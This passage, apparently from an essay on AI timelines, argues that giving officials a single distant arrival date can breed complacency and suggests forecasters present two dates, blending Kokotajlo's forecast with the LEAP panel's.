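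Sounding unhurried is also a risk, mainly for people with long timelines. An official who hears "probably 2045" may decide that nothing needs doing until 2040, and then neither the urgent work nor the slow work gets started. Ord says we are in a race without knowing whether it is "a sprint or a marathon", and that time matters in both. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that experts who rely on predictions under such uncertainty can undermine trust. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by giving two dates instead of one. If the forecaster weights Kokotajlo's forecast and the LEAP panel's equally, they would tell the official that AI has about a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2033, and an even chance of taking until the late 2030s or longer.
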